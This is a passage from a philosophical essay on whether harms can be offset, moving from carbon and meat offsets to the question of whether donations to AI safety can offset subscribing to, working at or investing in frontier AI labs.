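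Nobody is at greater risk than before, yet Carolina has surely acted wrongly. John and colleagues add that the same would be true if the crowd numbered ten billion and the bullets' paths were as complicated as carbon dioxide's. They conclude that returning everyone to their original level of risk isn't enough to undo a wrong.

The example is persuasive partly because of the order of events. Carolina fires before she has thought of the vest, so she puts everyone in more danger with no plan to reduce it. The shot can therefore be wrong on an *ex ante* theory. Nikita, by contrast, already plans to buy her trees when she books the flight. But Carolina would still seem to act wrongly if she had planned to throw the vest all along.

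The greater difference is that Carolina is trying to kill people, while Nikita wants a holiday and would be glad if her flight hurt nobody. Suppose instead that Carolina is a wedding guest who fires into the air for fun, with a one-in-a-million chance that a falling bullet kills another guest. She also fixes a loose roof tile that was just as likely to kill each of them. Firing the gun is no longer anything like murder, and some people will think the other guests have no complaint left. It is still foolish, because she could have fixed the tile without firing the gun, but that objection applies equally to Nikita.

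John and colleagues argue that any principled theory that condemns Carolina must also condemn ordinary offsetting, because the two cases have the same causal structure. However, causal structure doesn't include intention. Many non-consequentialists think that killing someone on purpose is worse than causing a death as a side effect, and John and colleagues themselves say it is plausible that an agent's attitude to her victims can affect whether her act is permissible. Broadhead and Placani make a related distinction between emissions, which are wrong only because of the harm they do, and acts that are wrong in themselves because they disrespect a person. On their view, cancelling the expected harm removes the objection to emissions, but no good deed elsewhere can stop the other acts from being wrong.

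So Carolina is a counterexample to the view that an act is permissible if it leaves everyone's risk unchanged. Barry and Cullity's narrower claim survives, because they say only that unchanged risk answers the charge of recklessness and that other objections may remain. The subscriber, the engineer and the investor are more like Nikita than Carolina, since none of them wants anyone to die. John and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on the mercenary. It is an impossibility result about how serious a wrong an offset can cancel.

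### Is it still better not to emit?

Baras accepts that people should offset the emissions they can't avoid, but denies that emitting and offsetting is morally as good as not emitting. One reason is that an offset rarely cancels the whole effect. The carbon in fossil fuels would have stayed out of the air for another 100 to 200 million years on average, whereas trees rot and release most of their carbon within about 100 years. This seriously undermines the figure of four hours, which assumes that the carbon stays out of the air. By the same arithmetic, trees that hold carbon for only 100 of the 1,000 years cancel about a tenth of the harm.

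When an offset takes effect years after the emission, warming happens faster and people and ecosystems have less time to adapt. Baras reports that Lufthansa charged €770 a tonne for an immediate reduction and €20 for one that would come ten years later. The usual offset calculators also leave out emissions from building aircraft and expanding airports, as well as any influence the traveller has on others. Baras, an ethics professor, worries about the example he sets. Some offset schemes also fail to deliver what they promise. Baras agrees that buying enough extra offsets could in principle solve all these problems.

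Even a perfect offset might not make up for being involved in the harm. Baras imagines that many people are secretly adding a toxin to a reservoir of drinking water. He thinks adding none is significantly better than adding some and then taking out the same amount, because it keeps you out of a harmful scheme. Garrett Cullity objects that greenhouse gases aren't poisons and that a small emission may do nearly as much good as harm. Baras responds by replacing the toxin with carrots, which are harmless in themselves. Because of a chemical already in the reservoir, two carrots in three make the water more toxic and one in three makes it less toxic. Throwing in a carrot and taking out another still seems to him as bad as doing the same with the toxin.

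Other colleagues asked Baras to suppose that emitting and offsetting leaves slightly less gas in the air than not emitting. They suggested it would then be fussy to refuse to emit just to avoid personal involvement. Baras agrees if the reduction is large, but not if it is small. If someone else will buy a private jet and burn slightly less fuel than he would, he thinks it would still be wrong for him to buy it. He accepts that the net effect on the climate matters more than personal involvement. Involvement is therefore a reason to stay at home rather than fly, but not a strong one when the offset does much more good than the flight does harm.

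### Offset, or do more good?

Stefánsson compares spending $6,000 on carbon offsets with giving it to the Malaria Consortium, a charity that prevents malaria. Offsetting an average American's lifetime emissions with that money saves between six months and seven years of life in total, spread over billions of people. Giving it to the Malaria Consortium saves one or two lives. Most people who die of malaria are small children, so each life saved adds more than 57 years.

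Broome answered that justice comes first. You may not harm some people to do greater good for others, so you have to cancel your own harm before you give to anyone else. Stefánsson replies that this would be a good answer if offsets helped the people whom your emissions harm, but they usually help other people and so don't satisfy the duty of justice. The main remaining reason to buy them is that they do some good, but a malaria charity does far more.

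People often feel that whoever breaks something should fix it. If you break Abel's window, mending Beatrice's bicycle doesn't make up for it. But Stefánsson points out that you owe the repair to Abel, whereas nobody can owe anything to the atmosphere. Your emissions might damage somebody's house or body, and the offset doesn't repair that damage.

Maheshwari, in *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good*, replies that offsetting may satisfy some of the duties you owe to particular people, even if not all, and that this is enough to favour it over donating to a more effective charity. Berkey, in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, is closer to Stefánsson, arguing that doing more good sometimes takes priority over offsetting risks you have unjustly imposed.

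Stefánsson takes the emissions as given and compares only ways of spending the money. Ladish heard the same objection to his ChatGPT donations, and it concerns the best use of money rather than whether the original act was permissible. Barry and Cullity think Stefánsson has left out an option, which is for Nikita to take a holiday she can reach by train and give the money she saves to the malaria charity. If a flight without offsets seriously endangers people, she can't excuse it by saying that she spent the price of the offset on malaria nets for somebody else. If she buys an offset that leaves nobody in more danger, she may have a good reply to someone who flies and gives to charity instead, but she would still have to explain why she didn't take the train.

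## What does the debate over meat offsets add?

Some meat eaters try to offset their harm to farm animals, as Nikita does with harm to the climate. They keep eating meat and pay an animal charity to spare as many animals as their diet harms, or to improve enough animals' lives to make up for that harm. A meat offset usually helps different animals from the ones the diet harms, whereas a carbon offset removes the same gas that a flight emits. This makes it harder to say what a meat offset has cancelled.

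### What it costs to offset a diet

In 2015 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calculated what it would cost to offset the meat he ate. He supposed that he got a third of his calories from meat, half of it beef and half chicken, which comes to about 0.3 cows and 42 chickens a year. Replacing the chicken with beef would cut the total to 0.6 cows, because a cow yields 135 times as many calories as a chicken. An organisation that evaluates animal charities estimated at the time that the best ones saved between 3 and 11 animals per dollar. At ten animals per dollar, offsetting the beef would cost six cents a year, and offsetting the original diet about $4.

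Alexander later warned readers of serious problems with this part of his post. But he had also argued that the idea would hold up even if his price were far too low. If the charities saved a thousand times fewer animals than claimed, offsetting the beef would cost $60 a year, and he thought most people would rather pay that than become vegetarian. When he returned to the subject in *Axiology, Morality, Law*, he put the cost of offsetting a typical diet at under $5, using an estimate he knew was disputed.

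Much of the benefit came from persuading other people to give up meat, which looks hypocritical. If everyone paid for somebody else to be a vegetarian, there would be no vegetarians. Alexander replied that the price would rise before that happened. Suppose a charity spends $60 on each person it wins over, and nine in ten of those people decide to donate $60 themselves and go on eating meat. The charity now needs ten donations, or $600, to produce one vegetarian. As the price climbs, the people who mind vegetarianism least will find it cheaper to change their diet. (They might also give up on the whole idea and do neither.)

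A current price comes from the donation platform FarmKind, which puts the cost of offsetting one meat eater's diet at $23 a month, or $276 a year. FarmKind's *How we estimate the impact of donations* (2024) explains the method. For each kind of animal, the calculation is roughly

*N* × *c* ÷ *r*,

where *N* is the number of animals that farms raise each year to feed one person, *c* is what it costs a charity to help one of them, and *r* is the fraction of an animal's lifetime suffering that this help removes.

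For land animals, *N* comes from United Nations food statistics for six English-speaking countries, with an allowance for animals that die before slaughter. The value of *c* comes from the charities' past results. For chickens raised for meat, *r* is about a half, because the Better Chicken Commitment, a set of standards for keeping them, reduces their suffering by roughly 50%. A donor therefore has to improve the lives of two chickens for each one her diet harms. Finally, FarmKind adds a margin for caution so that people don't believe they have offset their diet when they haven't.

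FarmKind calls the results ballpark figures, and *r* in particular depends on judgements about how much worse some kinds of pain are than others. One critic of the calculator put the price at about two cents a year. Another reader pointed out that matching the donation to the species is expensive. FarmKind doesn't let a donor make up for fish by helping shrimp, and offsetting about eight fish a year accounted for $117 of the total at the time. The same reader guessed that $10 might cover the whole diet if it all went to one very cheap shrimp or chicken charity.

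Amanda Askell, one of John's co-authors, questioned this kind of matching in *Can we offset immorality?* (2016). Suppose $50 to an animal charity would offset the harm to a cow, and $30 to a charity for humans would do as much good. If the $50 offset is acceptable because it leaves more wellbeing in the world, the $30 gift should be acceptable too.

### The animals that don't benefit

A supermarket chicken is already dead when somebody buys it. Buying it adds to demand, so farms can be expected to breed slightly more chickens, and the purchase harms those birds. A donation to a campaign for better barns helps different birds from those. In John and colleagues' terms, the donation is a non-compensatory, on-target offset, like the gift to the bricklayers' charity.

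Carbon offsets have an *ex ante* defence that meat offsets lack, because Nikita's trees protect the same people her flight puts at risk. Farm animals don't share risk in this way. Buying chicken causes an extra bird to hatch, and that bird may live and die in a shed that no campaign has reached.

The *ex ante* defence requires that individuals' prospects be no worse than before, but a bird that would otherwise never have existed had no earlier prospects to restore. This is a problem even if, as a defender could point out, the shopper isn't singling out any bird, because neither the birds harmed nor the birds helped have hatched when she pays. If a bird's life is so bad that it would have been better never to hatch, improving another bird's life doesn't make the first bird's life acceptable.

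This may be why MacAskill defends carbon offsets but rejects meat offsets. Schwarz points out in *Effective Altruistism and ethical consumerism* that MacAskill thinks it wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and donate to animal charities, even if less animal suffering results. Schwarz agrees, but notes that a strict utilitarian could not.

Zarick, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that carbon offsets began as a way to make up for emissions that organisations couldn't avoid, whereas most people on the forum can live without meat. The contrast holds for emissions from a steelworks, but not for those from a holiday flight, which is also avoidable.

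### Robust egg offsetting

In 2021, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an offset that would avoid the problem of different victims. He wanted to avoid eggs from factory farms, but they are in ice cream, pastries and pasta, and he couldn't choose which eggs other people cooked with. His solution was to separate paying for an egg from paying for a hen's welfare:

1. A farm that treats its hens well sells an egg on the wholesale market as an ordinary egg, at the ordinary price.
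2. The farm also sells a certificate for that egg, which covers the extra cost of producing it humanely.
3. The consumer eats an ordinary egg and buys the certificate.

Eating the egg raises demand by one egg, which on its own would lead factory farms to produce about one more. The certificate pays for a humane egg that raises supply by one, so factory farms have no reason to produce more. Christiano concluded that every hen who exists because of him would have a good life, as if he had kept his own hens and eaten their eggs.

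Christiano's scheme is harm prevention, in the previous section's terms. FarmKind's donor adds to the number of suffering chickens and then helps others, whereas Christiano's consumer doesn't add any if the market works as he expects. Nobody has to decide how many roomy barns make up for one cramped one. The scheme also works if everyone buys a certificate for every egg, because the price of ordinary eggs would then fall below what it costs a factory farm to produce them, and all eggs would be produced humanely.

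The offset has to match the harm closely, though. If the farm labels its egg as humane and sells it to someone who would have bought a humane egg anyway, it doesn't replace a factory egg, and the certificate offsets nothing. If the humane egg and the factory egg are sold in separate markets, the certificate may spare a hen in one country while the omelette adds a factory-farmed hen in another.

Offsets also face practical obstacles. *Egg offsets*, Manifold Markets' plan for trying out the idea, required a farm to produce the eggs and somebody to use them in place of ordinary ones without taking credit for it. The planners expected the obvious supplier to be hard to negotiate with, and buying its eggs in a supermarket instead raised verification problems.

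People can also arrange a trade. Jeff Kaufman describes one in *Ethics Trading* (2015). A vegan friend of his missed cheese, so Kaufman sometimes passes up meat he would otherwise have eaten, and in return the friend has some cheese. The friend considers this an improvement because producing cheese causes much less suffering than producing meat. The harms don't match exactly, since the cheese still harms dairy cows, and the trade works only if Kaufman would have eaten the meat.

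Offsetting a harm precisely is expensive. Christiano assumed humane eggs cost about $6 a dozen and ordinary ones about $2, and budgeted 50 cents an egg for certificates to leave a margin for error. He estimated that offsetting all the world's factory farming this way would cost about $300 billion a year, and would do at least 10 to 100 times less good than spending the same money on the animal welfare projects that excite philanthropists.

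Morgan, another commenter on the forum, made a similar comparison. If a humane egg costs 11 cents more than a caged one and a hen lays 300 eggs a year, keeping one hen out of a cage for a year by buying humane eggs costs $33. Morgan estimates that a dollar given to campaigns against cages does the same for 75 hens, which makes the campaigns about 2,500 times as cost-effective. This figure depends on a 2019 estimate of how many hens the campaigns help, but that estimate would have to be far too high to reverse the conclusion.

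### Should the money go where it does most good?

Claire Zabel argued in 2016 that offsetting goes against the values of effective altruism. One reason, which Ladish later considered, is that the charity matching a donor's own harm is unlikely to be the one that does the most good. She also thought the match was arbitrary, since someone who buys milk from a mistreated cow could help that cow, cows in general, all farm animals, or anyone at all. And she worried that offsetting makes people think about their own moral record when they should be thinking about those who suffer, often from things nobody caused.

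Alexander replied that few people give away everything they can. Someone who has pledged 10% of her income to the most effective charities may spend the other 90% as she likes, and if she spends $5 of it on offsetting her meat, the charities lose nothing. Persuading her to buy ice cream instead would leave animals worse off. Zabel answered that she had seen effective altruists urging one another to offset as part of doing good effectively, and that this did compete for money and attention meant for the best causes. She had already conceded that offsetting is better than nothing and is sometimes the most one can plausibly ask of people. He and Zabel disagree mainly about whether the money for offsets comes from personal spending or from donations to the best causes.

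FarmKind aims at people who would otherwise give nothing to animals and don't intend to change their diet. In January 2026, it recruited three competitive eaters for a provocative campaign, originally titled "Forget Veganuary" after the yearly drive to try a vegan diet. FarmKind estimates that the campaign raised between $16,700 and $59,300 and cost about $18,100, and admits that this is not an exciting result. One donor wrote in response that they had been using the calculator since hearing a podcast, planned to continue for life, and had less than a 5% chance of becoming a lifelong vegan. Their lifetime donations would be worth about $54,000 to the charities. This is one person's prediction, but it describes the kind of donor FarmKind hopes to reach. FarmKind believed that the campaign put few people off veganism, but didn't measure how many.

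Another reply to Zabel is that offsets express responsibility. FarmKind describes donating as a form of reparations for the animals a person has already eaten, which a change of diet can't provide, though it concedes that the donation can't help those animals either. On this view, the donation is like a debt, which a person should pay even if the money would do more good elsewhere. The analogy is limited because the animals are dead and can't be repaid. But the donor can still acknowledge that she did harm and help end such harm, much as Ladish wanted to do with his gifts to MIRI and GovAI.

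Both replies defend donating, but not eating meat. A critic of the FarmKind campaign at The Animal Turn, a podcast about animals, makes the same distinction. The critic thinks it is compassionate to tell people who find veganism impossible that there are other ways to help, but objects to telling them that eating animals is perfectly fine as long as they pay.

### Why not do both?

If meat offsets are cheap, a person who cares about animals can afford to donate as well as give up meat. Someone who gives $20,000 a year to charity could give $20,276 and still be a vegan. FarmKind itself says that donating and giving up meat aren't mutually exclusive. A low price for the offset shows that charities can help animals cheaply, but not that the harm to each animal is small.

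A meat eater can answer that she is willing to sacrifice only so much. If giving up meat would bother her as much as giving up $1,000, and $1,000 would help far more animals than her diet harms, she should give the money. The same goes for someone whose work would suffer so much on a vegan diet that she would earn and give less. This is a good argument for people who actually give the $1,000. Someone who weighs a vegan diet against donating $1,000, but then donates $276, has made a smaller sacrifice than either would have required.

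### What carries over to AI

The subscriber's nearest equivalent to an egg certificate would be paying another customer of the same lab to cancel for a month. If that customer would otherwise have kept paying, the lab's income is the same as if the subscriber had never signed up. A gift to alignment research is a looser match, because the lab keeps her $20 and the research is meant to reduce the danger in a different way. Going by Morgan's figures, a looser match might do far more good. But the subscriber then has to compare two very different effects, whereas Christiano only has to count eggs. AI resembles carbon in one way that meat doesn't, because the people a contributor endangers are also among those a safety donation is meant to protect.

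It is also easier to ask the subscriber why she doesn't both cancel and donate, since cancelling would save her $20 a month and let her give $40 instead of $20. Her best answer is Ladish's, that the chatbot makes her better at work that matters, but only people who do such work can give that answer. The engineer may not be able to quit and still give as much, because a job outside the lab might pay much less. If neither of them is going to stop, it is better that they donate than that they don't, but this would be true even if their contributions remained wrong.

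## Are some wrongs too serious to offset?

Many people think a passenger can offset a flight but deny that a murderer can offset a murder. In a comment on *the case for offsetting meat consumption*, one reader suggests that people reject murder offsets because murder already feels deeply immoral to them. Most people eat meat every day, so it doesn't feel immoral to them, and the reader expects them to react to meat offsets as they do to carbon offsets. If the reader is right, the intuition reflects what people already condemn and is little help with new cases. Few people have a settled feeling about paying for a chatbot whose maker might help to cause a disaster. Deciding whether such a payment is more like the flight or the murder requires an account of what separates the two.

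### Serious wrongs and broken rules

In *Can we offset immorality?*, Askell worries that the case for offsetting would also justify serious wrongs. If a donation makes it permissible to eat a steak because the world ends up no worse, a much larger donation should make it permissible to steal or torture. She offers three replies to people who judge acts by the harm they do. The first is that the worse an act is, the less likely that committing and offsetting it is a person's best option. The second is that offsetting serious wrongs would undermine valuable social norms. If rich people could offset murders by funding hospitals, nobody would be safe from them. The third is that someone who gets used to offsetting will probably do much less good than someone who tries to be as moral as she can.

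Askell concludes that people can offset at most trivial wrongs, but admits that her replies depend on facts that could have been different. For example, a man might commit one murder in secret, never harm anyone again, and out of guilt donate enough to save a hundred lives, when he would otherwise have given nothing. No norm would be weaker, and 99 more people would be alive. Most people would still say he acted wrongly, and it is hard to explain why using a theory that counts only harm.

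Alexander agrees that people can offset carbon but not the destruction of cities, though he doesn't think the seriousness of a wrong determines whether it can be offset. He distinguishes three standards. Axiology is about which states of the world are better. Morality, as he uses the word, consists of rules that people with limited foresight and energy can follow, and that let them trust one another. Law consists of rules that police and courts can enforce. Killing an annoying neighbour and failing to save a child from parasitic worms are about equally bad axiologically, because one person dies either way, but only the killing breaks a moral rule. Alexander concludes that "you can offset axiology, but not morality". Taking a flight makes the world worse without breaking any rule that people rely on, so the passenger can offset it by improving the world in some other way.

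Alexander imagines a power plant that emits a million tons of carbon a year, whose builder prevents 1.1 million tons elsewhere, and he can't imagine anyone objecting. Spitting in a stranger's face does far less harm, but he would feel uncomfortable offsetting it with a gift to a fund that prevents spitting, even if the fund worked. However, John and colleagues use an estimate of 0.000226 deaths per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would mean more than 200 deaths for each year the plant runs. If the builder could name those people, fewer observers would be comfortable with the offset.

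By Alexander's test, the subscriber, the engineer and the investor can probably all offset what they do, because no widely shared rule forbids buying a chatbot, working for a frontier lab or owning shares in one. But he notes that eating a cheeseburger in public hinders campaigners who want people to find it as horrifying as a bloody knife, and paying to offset the harm to the cow doesn't make up for that. Some people who fear AI would like work on more capable models to carry a similar stigma. An engineer who presents his donation as fully offsetting his work makes that stigma harder to establish.

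The test also seems to depend too much on which rules a society happens to have. In a society that accepts slavery, a slave owner breaks no shared rule, but paying to free someone else's slave doesn't make it permissible to keep his own. Alexander could reply that the test should use the best set of rules rather than the existing one. Foerster shows that this reply doesn't settle whether offsetting is allowed. If the best rules are those that would do the most good if everyone *complied* with them, they probably forbid offsetting, since doing the good act without the harmful one would be better still. If they are instead those that would do the most good if everyone *accepted* them, less demanding rules that allow offsets might achieve more, because people sometimes fall short of the rules they accept. Whether the engineer may offset his job would then depend on how much people in his position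 would be willing to give up.

The philosopher Richard Chappell broadened Alexander's idea in *Three kinds of offsetting* (2018) and proposed that people can offset diffuse harms but not violations of someone's rights. Your neighbours would violate your rights by murdering you, but not by breathing out carbon dioxide. Eating meat is a hard case because reasonable theories differ on whether factory farming violates animals' rights or only harms their welfare. Contributing to AI development looks like a diffuse harm, since the subscriber isn't singling anyone out.

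A commenter on Chappell's post replied that diffuse harms can wrong people too. If a factory dumps a lot of mercury in a river, some people downstream will fall ill, and it seems to wrong them even though nobody can say who they will be. The commenter added that it seems impossible to offset firing a gun into the air over a town to celebrate, or burying a nuclear bomb in a city for fun with a timer set to 200 years. Chappell said he would have to think about these cases. They suggest that some harms can't be offset even though they are diffuse. As with the bomb, nobody would choose the victims of an AI disaster, but people who contribute to faster AI development don't want a disaster and add only slightly to its probability.

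### Five principles that conflict

John and colleagues argue that wherever the line between the flight and the murder is supposed to be, it will be hard to defend. They prove that the following five principles can't all be true:

1. **Minimal Offsetting.** At least one act that would otherwise be wrong becomes permissible if the agent follows it with an offset that averts a similar harm to other people.
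2. **No Extreme Offsets.** At least one act is so wrong that no possible offset would make it permissible.
3. **Non-Arbitrariness.** If some offset works for one wrong act, then some offset, perhaps a larger one, works for any act that is only negligibly worse.
4. **Transitivity.** Wrong acts can be ranked consistently by seriousness: when A is no less serious than B, and B no less serious than C, A is also no less serious than C.
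5. **Deontic Density.** If one wrong act is noticeably worse than another, there is a possible act whose seriousness lies between theirs.

To see why they conflict, suppose that a donation to an anti-bullying charity can offset a light shove. By Deontic Density and Transitivity, there is a chain of possible acts, each only slightly worse than the one before, that runs from the shove through a bruise, a broken finger and a broken arm to murder and beyond. By Non-Arbitrariness, if some offset works for one act in the chain, some offset works for the next. Since an offset works for the shove, every act in the chain has one. The chain can end in an act as terrible as you like, so every wrong has an offset, which contradicts No Extreme Offsets.

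The proof covers only non-compensatory offsets, which help people other than those harmed. It doesn't apply if you drop a brick and catch it before it lands, because there is no injury to make up for. For the same reason, it wouldn't apply to a safety donation that prevented the harm the donor's contribution to AI development would otherwise have caused.

### Which principle is false?

John and colleagues give up Minimal Offsetting and conclude that no non-compensatory offset works, including an ordinary carbon offset. They point out that people already reject offsets for many small wrongs. For example, people don't think that giving a large sum to an anti-bullying charity makes it acceptable to punch a colleague. They suspect that people confuse two judgements about flying: that a passenger ought to donate afterwards, and that a passenger who donates has done nothing wrong. They also suspect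 bias, because many victims of emissions are poor strangers or people who haven't been born yet.

Some intuitions support Minimal Offsetting, though. Alexander describes a talk in which Askell imagined someone who gives her sister a paper cut and makes up for it by spending her life working for justice and saving thousands of people. He writes that pretty much everyone agrees this is okay. He would be less happy if she merely prevented one paper cut somewhere else. But people who say it is okay may mean that she is a good person overall, rather than that she was entitled to cut her sister. The claim that she is a good person overall is Foerster's thesis about blame.

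No Extreme Offsets is harder to give up, since doing so would permit genocide with a large enough offset. Alexander does say he would accept a murder that cured all cancer forever, but if the murder is necessary for the cure, it is a lesser evil rather than an offset. If the murderer could have cured cancer without killing anyone, the cure is a poor excuse for the murder.

Someone who rejects Non-Arbitrariness has to accept a sharp cut-off between wrongs that can be offset and wrongs that can't. In John and colleagues' example, giving $10,000 to a workplace safety group might offset breaking a colleague's arm, while giving millions wouldn't offset breaking it in a very slightly worse way. This is less absurd if the line is vague. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, yet a single grain isn't a heap, and we still accept that heaps exist. Practical rules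 also need lines. Alexander notes that the law treats people aged 17.99 and 18.01 differently even though they are equally mature. John and colleagues could answer that such a rule is only a convenient approximation, and that the wrongs themselves don't change suddenly at the line.

The cut-off would also matter less if the good needed to offset a wrong rose steeply just before it. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* measures how serious a wrong is, and that offsetting it takes 1/(1 − *s*) units of good. A wrong with *s* = 0.9 then needs 10 units, one with *s* = 0.99 needs 100, and one with *s* = 0.999 needs 1,000. At *s* = 1, no amount is enough. Non-Arbitrariness still fails at that point, but the wrongs just below it need more good than anyone could do.

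John and colleagues see little hope in rejecting Transitivity, because it seems easy to rank wrongs by how serious they are. Rejecting Deontic Density is more promising. It would mean that there is a wide gap in seriousness between the wrongs people can offset and those they can't. Foerster's discussion of Kant suggests where the gap might be. Kant thought that people must always fulfil some duties, such as the duty not to harm others intentionally, and a good deed elsewhere can't make up for breaking one of these. The duty to help others is looser, so whether you may decline to help Ben can depend on whether you have already helped Gail. Neither kind of duty clearly covers a contributor, who does more than fail to help but doesn't intend to hurt anyone.

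The first of John and colleagues' two objections to clumps is that the categories overlap. Killing someone recklessly is usually less serious than killing them while trying to injure them badly, but an extremely reckless and vicious killer may be worse than one who had only a weak intention to injure and many excuses.

The second objection, which they think is far more troubling, is about risk. If murder and a paper cut belong to different clumps, one can fill the gap with acts that have a 1% chance of being murder, a 2% chance, and so on. Firing a gun into a crowd is less serious than certain murder, and it gets worse as the chance of killing someone rises. To keep the gap, one would have to say that at some probability, a tiny increase makes the act far worse. A similar problem arises if killing one person is permissible when it saves enough others. Killing is then wrong if it saves one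 person too few, and it seems to get gradually worse as the number saved falls further.

Someone who wants to keep accepting carbon offsets probably gives up the least by treating the line between wrongs that can be offset and wrongs that are too serious to offset as vague. But this doesn't show where the line is, so someone who contributes to faster AI development still has to ask how serious her own act is.

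### A tiny chance of an enormous harm

A contributor risks a far greater harm than a murderer does but is far less likely to cause it. One answer is that the small chance makes the act minor. In the first section's example, a contributor who adds a one-in-a-billion chance of killing a million people does about as much expected harm as Nikita does by flying to Thailand. If the seriousness of a wrong falls in proportion to the probability of harm, the contribution is about as minor as the flight, and anyone who thinks Nikita may offset her flight should consider letting the contributor offset the contribution.

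On this answer, the size of the harm still matters because it is multiplied by the chance. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people and the chance stays at one in a billion, the expected harm rises to eight deaths. Getting help with emails then no longer seems comparable to taking a holiday flight. A defender could reply that each person still faces only a one-in-a-billion risk, and that nobody has a stronger complaint because everyone else would die too. Others will find it hard to believe that a small risk of ending humanity is no worse than eight billion separate small risks of one death each.

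The other answer is that some harms are too terrible to offset, however unlikely they are. In a LessWrong discussion about offset pledges for lab employees, one participant claimed that creating something that could end the world cannot be offset, partly because an adequate offset for some harms would cost far more than people who offset are used to paying. That reason would not hold if safety work turned out to be cheap enough. Extinction is also irreversible, so nobody could make up for an inadequate safety donation afterward, as a passenger can by replanting trees that burned down.

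A stricter version holds that no donation, however large, could entitle someone to add to the risk of extinction. John and colleagues reject this kind of absolutism because it makes an act seriously wrong if it has any chance of being a forbidden one, whatever its benefits. For example, a biologist who publishes research on a virus has a tiny chance of helping someone start a deadly pandemic. Even a donation to alignment research might conceivably help a lab build dangerous systems sooner, so the strict rule could forbid the donation as well as the contribution to faster AI development.

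The claim on LessWrong is more plausible for the whole project than for one person's small addition to it. Suppose a lab's chief executive believes that the system he is building has a 10% chance of killing everyone. His chance of causing the disaster isn't tiny, and his act is much closer to murder than to a paper cut. If the engineer shares responsibility for the whole project through complicity, he can't excuse himself by saying he brought the system forward by only an hour. If he is responsible only for the risk he adds, his act may be closer to Nikita's flight. The subscriber has the best case for being judged only on the risk she adds, since all she did was buy a product.

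## What kind of offset is a donation to AI safety?

Even if a contributor is responsible only for the small risk she adds, and that risk isn't too serious to offset, it still matters how her donation lowers it. Barry and Cullity offer a test for when someone can answer the charge of recklessly raising a risk by also lowering it.

### Four boat trips

Barry and Cullity's examples take place on the polluted river where Meg and Greg went boating. In the version that Berkey (2024) gives in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, a reply to their theory, each trip releases 100 units of toxin, enough to cause one expected cancer death in the town downstream. Suppose the river already contains 1,000 units, and that Meg is the boater in the first three cases:

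- **Boating and extracting.** Meg goes boating and runs an extractor that removes 100 units.
- **Business opportunity.** The townspeople pay Meg to remove 100 units. She does so, then goes boating and puts 100 units back.
- **Buying off the neighbour.** Meg has no extractor, but her neighbour Ned is about to go boating. She pays him to stay at home and goes herself.
- **Two rivers.** Greg goes boating on one river and removes 100 units from another, which has a different town downstream.

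In all four cases, the total amount of toxin is the same as if the boater had done nothing. Yet Barry and Cullity accept only boating and extracting. They compare the risk people end up facing with three baselines:

- **The Standard Baseline** is the risk people would face if the agent did none of the things in question.
- **The Moralized Baseline** is the risk they would face if she did only what she already had a duty to do to reduce their risk.
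- **The Attributional Baseline** is the risk they would face if she did nothing and the person she stopped didn't act either.

The agent's actions mustn't put anyone at much more risk than they would face under any of these baselines. The table shows the units of toxin in each case.

| Case | Actual | Standard | Moralized | Attributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boating and extracting | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
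| Business opportunity | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Buying off the neighbour | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 1,000 |
| Two rivers (the one Greg boats on) | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The Moralized Baseline decides the business opportunity, because the townspeople paid for a river with 900 units in it and Meg left them with 1,000. The Attributional Baseline decides the case of Ned. It leaves his toxin out of the comparison, so Meg gets no credit for stopping him. Greg fails even the Standard Baseline, because the test applies to each town separately and he has put the first one in more danger. (Barry and Cullity also have a fourth baseline, which combines these three for cases that mix their features.)

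Running the extractor is an example of sequestering, and paying Ned is an example of forestalling. If Barry and Cullity are right, someone who contributes to faster AI development can offset that contribution only with a donation that works like the extractor.

### Credit for stopping someone else

Chappell (2020) defends something close to buying off Ned in *Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?*, using a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. A woman with a barrel of toxic waste sees her neighbour about to pour his own barrel into a river. She pays him to dispose of it safely and then pours in hers, which ruins a farm downstream. Chappell blames the neighbour, because she paid to deal with one of the two barrels, while he did nothing until somebody paid him. He would have ruined the farm even if she hadn't been there, whereas she would have found another way to get rid of her waste if he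 hadn't been.

But if she would have dumped her barrel anyway and paid him only to ease her conscience, Chappell thinks they may share responsibility, though the neighbour bears more of it. A subscriber who would keep her chatbot even without a charity to support is in this weaker position.

A commenter on Chappell's post imagines pulling you into a boat just before a shark reaches you, then throwing you back because somebody offers $10. The shark eats you, as it would have without the rescue, but the commenter is clearly to blame. Chappell told another reader that he had been thinking of smaller harms, like those of ordinary carbon emissions. If lives were at stake, he said, the woman might well have to both pay off her neighbour and keep her own barrel out of the river. An AI catastrophe would kill a great many people, but one contributor's share of the risk is small and statistical, like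 the harm from a traveller's emissions, so it isn't clear which of his verdicts applies.

Berkey agrees with Barry and Cullity that Meg may not simply take Ned's place. If no extractor exists, nobody may boat on the river, and she can't get permission from the fact that Ned was going to do wrong. But he thinks their theory goes astray when an extractor is available. Suppose it costs $100 to remove 100 units, and Ned will stay at home for $50. Meg has three options:

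1. She spends $100 on extraction. Ned goes boating too, and the river ends up with 1,100 units.
2. She pays Ned $50 and keeps the other $50. The river again ends up with 1,100 units.
3. She pays Ned $50 and spends $50 on removing 50 units. The river ends up with 1,050 units.

The townspeople should want her to choose the third option, which costs her no more than the first. Yet Barry and Cullity's theory permits the first and forbids the third. In the third, she stops Ned, so the Attributional Baseline is 1,000 units, and the river is 50 units above it. In the first, she doesn't stop anyone, so Ned's 100 units count as part of the baseline. Berkey notes that Barry and Cullity consider a case in which forestalling reduces the overall risk but still don't think this justifies the risk the agent adds.

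Berkey instead proposes that Meg must spend at least what it would cost to remove all the toxin she adds, in whatever way lowers the risk most. Here, she must split $100 between Ned and the extractor. She may not just pay Ned and keep the rest, because his plan to do wrong would then make her trip cheaper.

A contributor might object that rival labs, unlike Ned, aren't planning to do anything wrong. But if what the labs do is permissible without an offset, her $20 a month doesn't seem to need one either.

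### Which donations work like the extractor?

No donation can remove an AI capability from the world, because once a lab has worked out how to train a stronger model, its staff keep that knowledge. If we treat the capability as the toxin, no donation can serve as the extractor, so Berkey's rule forbids the contribution however much the contributor gives.

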